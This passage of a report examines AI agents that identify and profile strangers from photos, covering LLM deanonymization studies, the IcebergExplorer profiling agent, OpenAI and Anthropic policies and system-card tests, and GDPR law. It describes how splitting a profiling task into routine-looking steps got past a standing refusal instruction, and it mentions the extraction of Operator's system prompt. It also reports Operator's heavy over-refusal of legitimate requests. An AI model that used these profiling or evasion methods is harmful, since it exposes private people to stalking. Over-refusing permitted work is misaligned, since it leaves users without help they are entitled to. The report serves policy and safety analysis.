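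*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind that used text instead of faces. The researchers selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarised what each person had posted, and the researchers removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person.

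The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people (67%). It named 25 wrongly and declined to answer for nearly all the others. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

These people were easier to find than most. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide, and removing the link doesn't remove years of posts about the same job. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the 67% to be too high for ordinary pseudonymous accounts. But they argue that the share of wrong guesses should apply to those accounts too, because a well-calibrated attacker would decline to guess in the harder cases. This argument is reasonable if the agent can tell which cases are hard.

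The researchers also tested the agent on 33 redacted interviews with scientists, from a set that Anthropic published. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Nobody could confirm the names, so this result is weaker.

An agent might do better or worse with face search results than with the forum posts in Lermen's test. The name often appears beside the picture, which makes the task easier than inferring the name from posts. But all the posts in Lermen's test came from one person, while a list of face matches may mix several people, and the agent has to separate them before it can name anyone.

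#### Choosing from a shortlist

The second part of the study is closer to that problem. Lermen and colleagues built a system that starts with a LinkedIn profile and looks for the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It first turns each profile into a list of numbers and finds the accounts with the most similar lists, much as a face search service does with templates. A language model then reads the 100 best candidates and picks one or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.

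The researchers set the system to answer only when it was confident enough to be right 99% of the time. At that setting, it found 4.4% of the people using numerical similarity alone and 45.1% with the language models added. The correct account was often on the shortlist but not at the top, and the language models singled it out by reading the candidates. An agent might do the same with a list of lookalikes, by noticing that only one lives in the right city.

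Larger pools made the task somewhat harder. At 90% precision (nine out of ten answers right), the system found 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. The researchers extrapolate to about 27% among 100 million, a far larger pool than any they tested. The system matched people by text, so these results don't reflect the errors that identical twins can cause in face search.

The study also gives a formula for what happens when some of the people have no match to find:

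precision = π·TPR ÷ (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of people who have a match. TPR is the share of those people whom the system names correctly, and FMR is the share whom it names wrongly. FPIR is the share of people without a match whom the system names anyway.

The formula also applies to faces. Take a hypothetical system with a TPR of 90%, an FMR of 2% and an FPIR of 10%. If nine in ten of the people searched for are in the index, about 97% of the names it gives are right. The same system's figure drops to 49% if only one in ten is in the index. An agent could therefore have very different accuracy figures in tests on Harvard students and on retired farmers, if the farmers are less likely to be in the index.

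A cautious system can cope with this by answering rarely. In another experiment, on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues calculated that their system could still find at least 9% of the identifiable people at 90% precision when only one search in 10,000 had a match. Such a system would not identify most people, but doubt about its answers would do little to protect those it named.

### Profiling

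*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent can find out about a person once it has a name. The system it tested, IcebergExplorer, starts with the person's correct full name and main affiliation, such as a university. The study's accuracy figures therefore don't measure how often face search and naming succeed.

The attacker in the study is a stranger who uses ordinary search tools and language models. He wants as many accurate and sensitive facts as he can get, perhaps for phishing or harassment, though the researchers also consider recruiters and companies that enrich their customer data. The information comes from publishers who mostly mean no harm, such as a university that announces its prizewinners, and the victim controls few of these pages. Chen and colleagues define a privacy violation using the theory of contextual integrity, in which information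 causes harm when it leaves the setting it was shared in, so even a public fact can be misused.

They sort the information into three tiers:

- Direct identifiable information is stated outright, such as an email address or a link to a profile.
- Contextually inferred information follows from a single source that doesn't state it. Someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne.
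- Aggregated mosaic information appears in no single source. An agent has to combine several.

One volunteer's profile shows how the third tier works. The volunteer's posts included cafés near work in one city, weekend visits to another city, and meals at expensive restaurants in both. The agent used these posts to work out a weekly travel routine, the location of the family home and a rough income bracket. The volunteer was shocked and confirmed all of it.

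In a separate survey of 60 people, respondents rated the third tier as the most invasive, but they disagreed widely about whether a stranger who systematically researches public information invades privacy.

#### How IcebergExplorer works

The system works in up to five rounds. In each round, a language model writes search queries based on the name, the facts found so far and the gaps in the profile. It scores the search results for relevance, novelty and likely value, and opens only the promising pages. It then extracts the relevant passages and checks that they concern the right person. A model that can read images looks for text, places and companions in the photos.

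New facts can be added to the profile, replace older ones or lead the system to delete an entry it no longer treats as true. At the end of the round, the model looks for conclusions that follow from several sources together and suggests where to search next.

The main test covered 30 first authors from a computer science conference, all of whom had consented. Academics have publications, staff pages and professional profiles, so the researchers describe them as a worst case. Human reviewers checked every fact. Three doctoral students in computer science did the same research by hand for comparison.

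| Who did the research | Time per person | Facts found | Facts correct | Photos correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 minutes | 96 | 93% | 83% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 70 | 92% | 77% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 14 minutes | 101 | 79% | 77% |
| IcebergExplorer with Qwen3 | 2 minutes | 19 | 78% | 15% |
| Human experts | 18 minutes | 15 | 100% | 40% |

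The study's main claim is over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, but no single row of the table fully supports this. The price is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes, longer than the humans. GPT-4o was fast and accurate but refused in 30% of runs. The claim is still roughly right, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro costs far less than 18 minutes of an investigator's time.

The agent with Gemini found about six times as many facts as the students, but about seven of its 96 facts were wrong, while the students made no errors. With GPT-4.1, about 21 of the agent's 101 facts were wrong. The reviewers also counted facts in the smallest units they could verify, which may favour a system that writes everything down over a student who notes only what seems important. They could check only the facts that had been found, so it is unknown how many the agent and the students missed.

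Accuracy varied with the type of claim. Averaged over the four models, 97% of claims about accomplishments were right, but only 52% of claims about personality, values and beliefs were. Survey respondents rated location as one of the most sensitive categories, and it may be the only fact a stalker needs. Claims about where people live or have lived were right 87% of the time.

The photo column measures how often the system, given a name, found a genuine picture of the person. Face search works in the opposite direction, from a picture to a name, and the column doesn't measure how often that produces the right name.

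Ordinary assistants did much worse in the same test. Without web search, they got almost nothing right. With search and reasoning switched on, GPT-4o found about nine facts per person, 92% of them correct. Meta AI's research mode produced 18 facts per person, but fewer than 1% were correct. A long, fluent profile therefore doesn't show that the agent has identified anyone correctly.

Chen and colleagues then ran IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 on 30 volunteers with more varied backgrounds, who checked the results themselves. It took six minutes per person and found 68 facts, 92% of them correct. The main result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to computer scientists, although the researchers say that about half of their primary participants were scholars. The models are now old (the Gemini version dates from March 2025), and a current one would probably find more.

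#### Tests of defences

The researchers tested one defence that AI companies could use, a standing instruction telling the model not to help identify or profile private individuals. They tried it with four models on four stages of IcebergExplorer: scoring search results, extracting text, updating the profile and drawing conclusions across sources. The instruction blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and stage. In the other, GPT-4o blocked 6.9% of the requests to draw conclusions, but that figure may include garbled output, which the researchers also counted as a success for the defence.

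Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the wording of the requests. Each one looked like a routine data-processing job, and none explicitly asked the model to profile a person. The test covered only one written instruction, which an attacker who builds his own agent would leave out. A provider that looked at the whole trajectory would have more information than a model that sees one stage at a time, but the study didn't test this.

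For individuals, the researchers tried planting text on personal web pages, either instructions for the model to ignore its task or false facts for the agent to pick up. The best result against any model was 0.23%.

Their suggestions for publishers are untested. A university could announce a prize winner by initials instead of full name, avoid linking people's profiles automatically, and remove hidden data from files before posting them. Of the 49 images that IcebergExplorer collected, seven still contained hidden data such as the camera model, the creator or the location.

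Asking for pages to be taken down did help some volunteers. They used the agent's report to find which pages were responsible, and the researchers helped them file erasure requests, which got original pages and copies removed. This process is slow, and the victim has to run the search first.

### Joining the steps

If matching, naming and profiling were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right in about 73% of searches (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so more than one search in four would contain an error.

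The errors are probably not independent, because a person with one blurred photo, a common name and no staff page is hard to match, name and profile. If the errors fall on the same people, more of the other searches succeed from start to finish. When three steps are each right 90% of the time on the same group of people, the whole chain is right between 70% and 90% of the time. It is right 70% of the time if each step fails on a different 10% of people, and 90% if every step fails on the same 10%. The 73% expected from independent errors is near the bottom of that range.

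The available figures come from different groups of people. NIST tested travellers and celebrities, Lermen and colleagues tested forum users, and Chen and colleagues tested mostly academics. Multiplying their results would give a number that looks precise but doesn't describe any real group.

An agent's cross-checking could raise or lower the figure. Cross-checking helps when the agent has evidence that doesn't depend on the face. For example, if the photo was taken on a train in Boston last week and the candidate has lived in Perth for years, a careful agent should drop her. Lermen's results suggest that this kind of comparison can be very effective.

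Checking a candidate helps much less when the agent compares her details only with each other. A lookalike's employer, friends and social media accounts will be consistent because they belong to the same real person. IcebergExplorer compares new pages with the name it was given at the start, which keeps it from collecting pages about someone else. If that name were wrong, the same check would make it keep the wrong woman's pages and discard the right one's. A second face search with the same software would probably repeat the original mistake.

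Checking also makes an agent answer less often. Suppose it catches two thirds of the wrong results from the 73% chain but also throws out a tenth of the right ones (again, invented figures). About 88% of the profiles it delivers are then correct, up from 73%, but the share of all searches that end in a correct profile falls from 73% to 66%. Fewer bystanders are mistaken for someone else, and a stalker can put more trust in the answers he gets.

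None of these studies measured the whole process, from a face to a profile. A study that did would need volunteers who agreed to have their photos submitted to a face search service, and it would have to record false matches to people who had not agreed to take part.

Research on the later steps is also scarce compared with other work on privacy. In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy published at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 92% dealt with models memorising their training data or with protecting users' chats from direct leaks. At most 8% together covered three other topics, which were agents leaking information they have access to, models inferring personal traits, and profiling, in which models collect scattered facts about someone from the web. They describe a case of profiling in which ChatGPT's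 research mode found the name of someone's cat, the sort of detail people use to recover a password, in a comment hidden in a web page's code.

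## What AI companies forbid and what their tests measure

OpenAI wrote its first rules about faces for a chatbot that answers questions about photos, before it offered agents that could send the photos elsewhere. It announced GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, in March 2023, but four months later it was still withholding face analysis. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported the reasons. Some jurisdictions require consent before a company uses a person's biometric data, which includes face measurements. OpenAI was also unsure whether the model would make inappropriate remarks about people's gender or emotions, and feared it would invent names. Microsoft, which was testing image analysis in its Bing chatbot, blurred faces automatically.

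Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that GPT-4 could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, but did not match faces against pictures from the internet the way Clearview AI and PimEyes do. That distinction was fair in 2023, but it matters much less once a model can open PimEyes in a browser. An agent that takes a name from a web page is less likely to invent one, though it can still report a lookalike's name. The consent problem remains when another company does the matching, and it becomes harder to say which company should have asked for consent.

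OpenAI knew that the rule made the feature less useful to blind people. Jonathan Mosen, a blind podcaster in New Zealand, was an early tester through Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. In its system card for GPT-4's image input, OpenAI said it hoped to find a way for blind users to identify people as sighted people do, while addressing concerns about privacy and bias. Until then, the model would describe people without naming them.

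The company also studied a sample of its testers' traffic from July and August 2023 to see how they used the model for a few sensitive purposes, including identifying people. So it considered identification from photos worth measuring separately, which makes a gap in its later tests more noticeable.

### From naming a face to searching for one

OpenAI also applied the naming rule to Operator, an agent released in January 2025 that uses a web browser on a user's behalf. Security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The blog post *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) includes extracts. The prompt forbade Operator to name any real person in an image, however famous, or to say who that person looked like. If Operator recognised someone, it had to say that it didn't know who they were.

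Most of these instructions concern what the model itself recognises ("You cannot recognize people"), and Operator could have uploaded the photo of the woman on the train to a face search service without recognising her. But the ban on revealing the names of people in images applies however the model learned the name, so Operator would arguably have broken it by reporting a name that it found through PimEyes. The prompt also told Operator to ignore names in image descriptions. If that includes captions, it rules out one of the easiest ways to get from a match to a name.

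Neither passage clearly forbids the upload. On a strict reading, Operator could have submitted the photo, opened the matching pages and then declined to give the name. By then, the face search service would already have had the woman's picture.

A more general instruction required Operator to refuse tasks that could cause or facilitate harm, and listed "invasion of privacy" as one example. This fits face search better, but the model has to decide for itself whether looking up a stranger is an invasion of privacy. That is harder to judge if the user says he only wants to return a scarf the stranger left behind.

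Telling the model to claim ignorance can also lead users to ask for a search, because "I don't know who this is" sounds as if the assistant just lacks the information. If the assistant openly refused, an honest user would at least know that the company doesn't want its product to identify people.

### Tests of Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) includes a test of whether the agent would search for sensitive personal data. Operator scored 100%, meaning it did nothing unsafe in any of the test cases. It scored 97% on tests of illicit activities and of prohibited purchases. OpenAI warned that a perfect score does not guarantee the same performance in real use.

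Operator scored 100% on the personal data test, but a model that refused every request would have done the same. On ChatGPT's standard test of over-refusal, Operator wrongly refused 45% of legitimate requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had deliberately made the first release especially cautious. The over-refusal test used ordinary chat requests, so it doesn't show how often Operator refused someone with a good reason to look for a person.

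OpenAI also asked outside testers in twenty countries to try to get past Operator's safeguards. It advised them not to request anything that could cause real harm, so in some cases the testers built mock websites and databases. Tests of face search need the same precaution, because a fully realistic test would submit a real person's face to a real service. A mock service that returns invented matches would avoid this and still show whether the agent uploads the photo.

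In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with tools for research and for running code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) contains a rule that bars the agent from going online to find or infer "personal data over which people have high expectations of privacy". This is much closer to a rule against profiling than the old ban on naming faces was. Because it includes inference, it covers conclusions that no single web page states, like the one that Chen and colleagues' system reached about a volunteer's weekly travel and family home.

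The rule depends on the kind of information, and the phrase "high expectations of privacy" leaves a lot to judgement. It probably doesn't cover a job title on a company's staff page, but it probably does cover a home address, even though people-search sites sell addresses openly. A name is harder to classify, because the woman on the train freely tells hers to colleagues and shopkeepers but reasonably expects a stranger across the aisle not to know it.

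In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks. OpenAI also ran two sets of chat tests on personal data. The harder set used realistic conversations with many exchanges, in several languages.

| Agent | Test | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Searching for sensitive personal data | 100% |
| Operator | Legitimate chat requests not refused | 55% |
| ChatGPT agent | Privacy-invasive tasks | 98.5% |
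| ChatGPT agent | Personal data, standard chat tests | 98.8% and 99.6% |
| ChatGPT agent | Personal data, harder chat tests | 93.2% |

The drop to 93.2% means that about one answer in fifteen on the harder set was unsafe. OpenAI's earlier model, o3, scored 92.5% on the same set, so the new agent was barely better. The conversations were designed to be hard, so ordinary users would see a lower failure rate.

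None of the scores separately covers requests in which a user attaches a photo and asks who is in it. The card's table of image tests has rows for hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content, but none for identifying people. OpenAI may have included photos among its privacy-invasive tasks, though the description of that test doesn't mention them.

Outsiders had little part in testing the privacy refusals. OpenAI brought in human testers to attack ChatGPT agent, but they worked on biological risk and on prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page hijack the agent. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a database hosted by MIT, lists OpenAI's usage-policy tests as internal datasets. The only outside testing it lists is biology work by a company called SecureBio. The entry also reports no known incidents involving the agent.

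### Blocked sites and limited uploads

Some safeguards don't depend on the model's judgement. OpenAI blocks ChatGPT agent from opening certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activities. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the blocklist covers the agent's browser and its connectors, which link it to outside sources such as email. OpenAI doesn't name the sites, so the public can't tell from its documents whether PimEyes or FaceCheck.ID is blocked.

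A blocklist of face search services works however the user words the request, so a stalker can't get past it by claiming that he wants to return a scarf. But it would also stop a woman from using the agent to find explicit photos of herself, and someone has to update it as new services open.

The owner of a company workspace can ask OpenAI to add a single web address, or a whole domain with its subdomains, to its list of blocked sites. An employer that doesn't want its staff to run face searches through the agent can therefore have those sites blocked instead of relying on the model to refuse.

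ChatGPT agent also has a terminal for running typed commands. At launch, OpenAI limited the terminal's network access to GET requests, which fetch data from the web, and allowed them only for downloading images, certain datasets and related information. Uploading a file normally takes another kind of request, so the limit should have kept the agent from uploading a photo through the terminal. However, OpenAI introduced the limit to protect users from prompt injection, and it does not apply to the browser.

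Other safeguards rely on the user to supervise the agent. The agent asks for confirmation before it sends an email or completes a purchase, and on sensitive sites a "watch mode" pauses its work if the user stops paying attention. OpenAI also tested the agent on eight tasks in which it might reveal sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. These measures protect the user from the agent's errors. They don't protect the person in the photo, because only the user is asked to confirm each step, and a user who wants her address will approve.

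Usage limits are similarly weak protection for one individual, because a stalker may need only one request. According to the help page, Plus subscribers get 40 agent requests a month and Pro subscribers get 400, and steps within a task don't count toward the limit. These limits may slow someone who wants to identify everyone in a crowd.

### What the 2026 policies forbid

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a rule that covers face search services. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, tells users not to use agents to operate "facial recognition or biometric identification software or websites". The rule applies whether the model or another company matches the face, because an agent that uploads the woman's photo to PimEyes is using a facial recognition website.

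The sentence has no exception for consent, so taken literally it would also stop people from having an agent search for their own faces. But the help page presents its list as examples of how Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to agents, and that policy permits analysis or tracking that the individuals concerned have agreed to. (The current version takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.) A search for one's own face is therefore probably allowed, but a user who reads only the help page would conclude the opposite.

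The policy exempts journalism unless it serves a purpose that the same section prohibits. That section lists facial recognition as an example of tracking people without their consent, so a reporter who wants to identify a man in a video of an assault could read the policy as either allowing or forbidding it.

Anthropic's rules on profiling depend mostly on what the profile is for. The policy bans compiling dossiers to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone. It also bans building profiles for sale or disclosure without the person's knowledge and agreement, if the profiles further another prohibited use. The help page also bans profiles based on protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or "personal circumstances", a phrase that could cover almost anything. The rules may therefore permit an old friend's request for a named person's address but forbid the same request from a stalker.

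Much of this wording is older than current agents. In June 2024 Anthropic already barred users from collecting biometric data, including facial recognition, without permission. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*, from 2025, kept the restrictions on surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. The help page is especially useful for judging outside identification because it explicitly mentions websites.

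The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on 20 November bans using OpenAI's products for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and for "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces". It also bans attempts to compromise others' privacy, including profiling people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. It does not mention face search services.

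The two specific bans are a poor fit for the man on the train. He is using a database of faces that PimEyes built, not building one himself, and it is debatable whether this counts as using OpenAI's services "for" a database. A search with a saved photo isn't obviously "real-time" either. I-XRAY comes much closer to that, because it worked from live video of people on the street and the subway.

The remaining rule is the general ban on profiling. A home address combined with the names of relatives seems private enough to fall under it, but a name from a public staff page may not be. OpenAI's policy therefore probably forbids an agent from using a photo of someone's face to find their home address, but is less clear about an agent that finds only their name.

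The two specific bans resemble entries in the EU's list of prohibited AI practices, which OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* sets out for customers. OpenAI's rules are broader in places. For example, its ban on real-time identification in public applies to every user, while the EU's applies to law enforcement.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
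| Facial recognition | Bans face databases without consent and real-time remote identification in public | Bans facial recognition as a way of tracking people without consent |
| Face search services | No explicit rule | Agents may not use facial recognition software or websites |
| Tracking | Bans monitoring private or sensitive information without authorisation | Bans monitoring location, biometrics, movements, online activity or associations without consent |
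| Profiling | Bans profiling private or sensitive information without authorisation | Bans dossiers meant to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm, and some profiles made for others |
| Police use | Requires OpenAI's approval | Bans use in decisions to investigate or arrest, and for monitoring; government contracts may differ |

Google, xAI, Meta and Perplexity set their own terms, so these two columns don't stand for the whole industry.

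The rows on police use matter for tools like InquiryIQ, Clearview's prototype research agent. Anthropic bans using Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate, or to build or improve the kinds of surveillance tools it prohibits. These rules would still apply if Clearview got Claude through a cloud provider. But Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI reviews law enforcement uses and can grant exceptions to particular partners. Neither company's public policy is therefore enough to determine what a given agency may do.

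### Whose permission an agent needs

Face search services also have their own rules. PimEyes allows people to search only for themselves or for someone who consents, so the man on the train would break its rules with or without an agent. If the agent ran on Claude, the search could violate Anthropic's policy a second time, because the policy also bans getting around other platforms' terms.

FaceCheck.ID sells an API, so it clearly accepts automated searches, but paying for the API does not give a developer the AI company's permission. Anthropic makes users responsible for everything their agents do "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". A dating-safety app could therefore have a valid contract with FaceCheck.ID and still violate Anthropic's terms. The exception for consent concerns the people the app analyses, and the dating match in the photo has not agreed to the search, even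 if the app's user has.

A face search service could also use technical means to keep agents out. According to the AI Agent Index, ChatGPT agent attaches a cryptographic signature and a label that points to chatgpt.com to every web request. PimEyes could check for that signature and block the agent, or show it a reminder that users may search only for themselves. For agents that sign their requests, PimEyes wouldn't have to rely on the customer's honesty.

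### Tests of the 2026 models

Usage policies are rules for customers, and they don't show whether a model will go along with a customer who breaks them. The newest system cards only partly cover this.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement in its agent tests, which now score the model's actions as well as its final answer. This matters for face search because an agent that uploads a photo and then declines to name the person has already shared that person's photo with another company. A grader that saw only the final answer would count this as a success.

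OpenAI built the tests from difficult examples of real use and ran them without the finished product's other safeguards, so blocking a website, for example, would not improve the score. The results may understate how safe the product is, and OpenAI says the error rates don't represent typical use. Astra performed as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across OpenAI's safety tests. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests, so OpenAI no longer seems to accept the heavy over-refusal it built into Operator.

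The card's overview gives violent attack planning and fraud as examples of harmful requests to agents. Covert identification of a stranger is harder to recognise as harmful than either, since the same steps could serve a harmless purpose. For images, OpenAI reused the tests it had introduced with ChatGPT agent. The original table for those tests had no row for identifying people.

Anthropic has a test aimed more directly at surveillance, a "tracking and surveillance suite" of multi-turn conversations. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes an update to this suite and reports that the model tended to raise concerns earlier than previous models, for example by asking what a requested item was for before starting work on it. In a face search, an agent should ask before it uploads the photo. Asking won't stop a user who lies, but it lets an honest user explain that the photo is her own.

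Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes tests of malicious computer use, in which a user asks an agent to do something harmful on a computer it controls. Opus 5 did about as well as or better than Opus 4.8 across the card's tests of agent safety. It also had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models. These results are broad, and a model can do well on average while handling one type of request badly.

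The card also reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, than through the API with no system prompt. The website adds safety instructions that a developer's product might lack. This is a reason to expect weaker refusals when a business connects its own face search tool to the model, unless it writes comparable instructions. Such a business is also more likely to describe the search to the model as routine work.

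Some "agentic safety" scores don't cover harmful users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card that also covers Claude Mythos 5, places Mythos 5 between two other models on safety tests for coding and computer use, which measure how vulnerable the agent is to malicious attacks. An agent could resist every hidden instruction on a web page and still carry out a stalker's request, because the stalker is the user it is supposed to obey.

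### What a refusal rate can prove

OpenAI's 98.5% for ChatGPT agent is the most relevant number in these cards. If the grading was sound, the agent refused nearly all the requests in the test. How well this result applies to face search depends on how many tasks the test included and what they involved, but OpenAI has not published the tasks.

The number of tasks matters most for perfect scores. If an agent passes all n independent tasks, the highest failure rate p that is compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, comes from this equation:

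(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n

OpenAI reports a score of 100% for Operator on personal data but gives no number of tasks beside it. A perfect score on 50 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. With 1,000 tasks, that upper limit falls to about 0.3%. OpenAI does give the number of tasks for a related test, in which ChatGPT agent refused ten times out of ten to make decisions about matters like housing or credit from highly sensitive personal data. An agent that failed 26% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all ten.

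If each task in the test behind the 98.5% figure counted once, as a pass or a fail, the test must have had at least 65 tasks, because no smaller number gives a percentage that rounds to 98.5. One failure in 65 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%, though a much larger test would give a more precise estimate. Even a true failure rate of 1.5% would mean 150 completed tasks for every 10,000 such requests.

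The choice of tasks is a bigger problem than their number. If ten of 1,000 privacy-invasive tasks involve a face search service, an agent could fail all ten and still score 99%. Most of the other tasks might involve medical records or bank details, which are easy to recognise as private. An average over the whole set can't show how the agent responds to a friendly request to identify someone in a photo.

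Companies have good reason not to publish every test task, because developers could train models on the answers and people looking for weaknesses would learn which requests get through. But a company could publish the number of tasks in each category, the scoring rules and a few examples with little of either risk. For face search, the most informative examples would be pairs of requests that differ only in whose face is in the photo, such as the user's or a stranger's. These would show whether a model protects strangers without also refusing users who search for their own face.

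Secret test sets are most useful for comparing two models on the same tasks, as OpenAI does with Astra and its predecessor. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Operator scored 100% and ChatGPT agent scored 98.5% on tests that were described differently, so the lower score is not evidence that the newer agent was worse.

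In Chen and colleagues' study, a standing instruction against profiling blocked almost nothing when the task was divided into parts, because no single request looked invasive. A test made up of openly invasive requests would not have predicted that result, even if every model had refused all of them. Good scores on such a test might therefore be a poor guide to how models handle divided tasks.

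## What the law says about submitting a stranger's face

Suppose the man photographed the woman on a train in Hamburg. He gives the photo to an agent, which uploads it to PimEyes and returns her name and address. The main law here is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which the UK kept in similar form when it left the EU. The GDPR places duties on whoever controls a particular use of personal data, so responsibility can shift from one step of the search to the next. The rulings below concern face search services, websites and other businesses, not AI agents, so applying them to an agent takes some inference.

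### When a photo becomes biometric data

A photo of a recognisable person is personal data, so a company needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR to store it or pass it on. Article 4(14) reserves the term "biometric data" for data from "specific technical processing" that allows or confirms someone's unique identification. The law's preamble adds that a photograph counts only when someone processes it in this way. In the Hamburg case, this happens when PimEyes computes a face template, and the agent may only have sent a file.

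A British court, the First-tier Tribunal, made the same distinction in its 2023 decision on Clearview AI. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) quotes the earlier tribunal's conclusion that an uploaded picture is the personal data of the person shown, while the vectors computed from it fall under the stricter rules of Article 9.

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing biometric data to identify someone unless one of ten exceptions applies. Most cover matters such as employment law, health care and court claims. The two a face search service could most plausibly use are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public".

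The woman on the train has not consented. She also hasn't clearly made her biometric data public, even if she posts holiday pictures, because she published the pictures and not a biometric template made from them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, takes this view in its guidelines on police use of facial recognition. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the argument is strong, especially for the many photos that somebody else posted.

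Consent also has to be specific. Fox Rothschild's *Biometric Consent Cannot Cure Excessive Data Collection* (2026) describes a €2.59 million fine on a Croatian casino company that took players' fingerprints. Players could show an identity card instead, but those who gave fingerprints had to consent to their use for identification, statistics, profiling and other purposes all at once. The company also couldn't show why it needed prints from four fingers. A face search service that asks someone for consent to search for their own face should therefore ask separately before using the photo for anything else.

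When someone searches for their own face, their consent covers only their own template. The First-tier Tribunal thought it inevitable that a Clearview search would process the vectors of UK residents in the index during the comparison, whoever was in the uploaded photo. The search still compares the person's face with those of people who never agreed to be in the index, and the service needs a legal basis for that too.

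### The exemption for private users

The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". According to its preamble, such activity must have no connection with professional or commercial work, and examples include letters and address books. Someone who looks up a stranger out of curiosity and tells nobody may be exempt. A stalker may also be exempt from the GDPR, although stalking and threats remain crimes.

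Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice limit the exemption. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court refused it to a Swedish woman who had written about her fellow parish workers on a website that anyone could read. The man would therefore lose the exemption if he posted the woman's name online. In *Ryneš* (2014), the court refused it to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. One could argue from *Ryneš* that identifying people photographed in public is not a purely private activity, but a court could easily distinguish one upload from a camera that records continuously.

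A landlord checking a tenant can't use the GDPR's exemption for private processing, and neither can the developer of a dating-safety app. AI companies can't rely on their users' exemption either. According to its preamble, the GDPR still applies to those who "provide the means" for private processing, which certainly includes PimEyes and may include an agent's provider.

### Who is responsible for the upload?

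A controller decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. Controllers who make these decisions together are joint controllers. A contract can assign the roles, but a court will look at who actually made the decisions.

PimEyes is the controller of its own index. The First-tier Tribunal's reasoning about Clearview suggests that PimEyes is also a joint controller of each search. The tribunal held that Clearview and its client were joint controllers because Clearview allowed searches only for purposes it approved of, and because the client supplied the picture while Clearview did the matching. This is not settled law, because First-tier decisions don't bind other courts and the Upper Tribunal has since set this one aside for other reasons, while keeping its findings of fact.

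The operator of a dating-safety app is also easy to classify, because it decided to identify people and chose the service that does it. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a website operator that embedded Facebook's "Like" button shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By the same logic, the app's operator would be responsible for sending the photo to FaceCheck.ID, and FaceCheck.ID would be responsible for its index.

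It is harder to say whether the AI provider is a controller or a processor. If the man writes "upload this to PimEyes and open the links", the provider appears to be a processor following instructions. If he only asks who the woman is, the agent has to choose the method itself. Article 28(10) of the GDPR treats a processor as a controller if it decides the purposes and means of processing itself. A court would have to decide whether the model's choice counts as a decision by the company that trained it and gave it a browser. The company would struggle to defend itself by saying that no employee made the choice, because a company is responsible for automated processing that it designed.

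A usage policy is a weaker reason to treat the AI provider as a controller. The tribunal relied on Clearview's approval of its clients' purposes, and AI companies also tell customers which purposes are acceptable. But nearly every online service has such rules. If the rules alone created joint control, a company would take on more liability by restricting how its service is used.

On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a hosting provider can be a joint controller of the personal data in advertisements on its site if it exerts a decisive influence over the processing for its own purposes, Gibson Dunn (2026) reported. The usual liability protection for neutral intermediaries does not remove the host's GDPR duties. An AI provider that keeps users' photos to improve its models has a purpose of its own, and would be a controller at least for that use. A lawyer could argue that the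 ruling extends to the upload itself, but the court has not endorsed that argument.

### The ban on scraping faces

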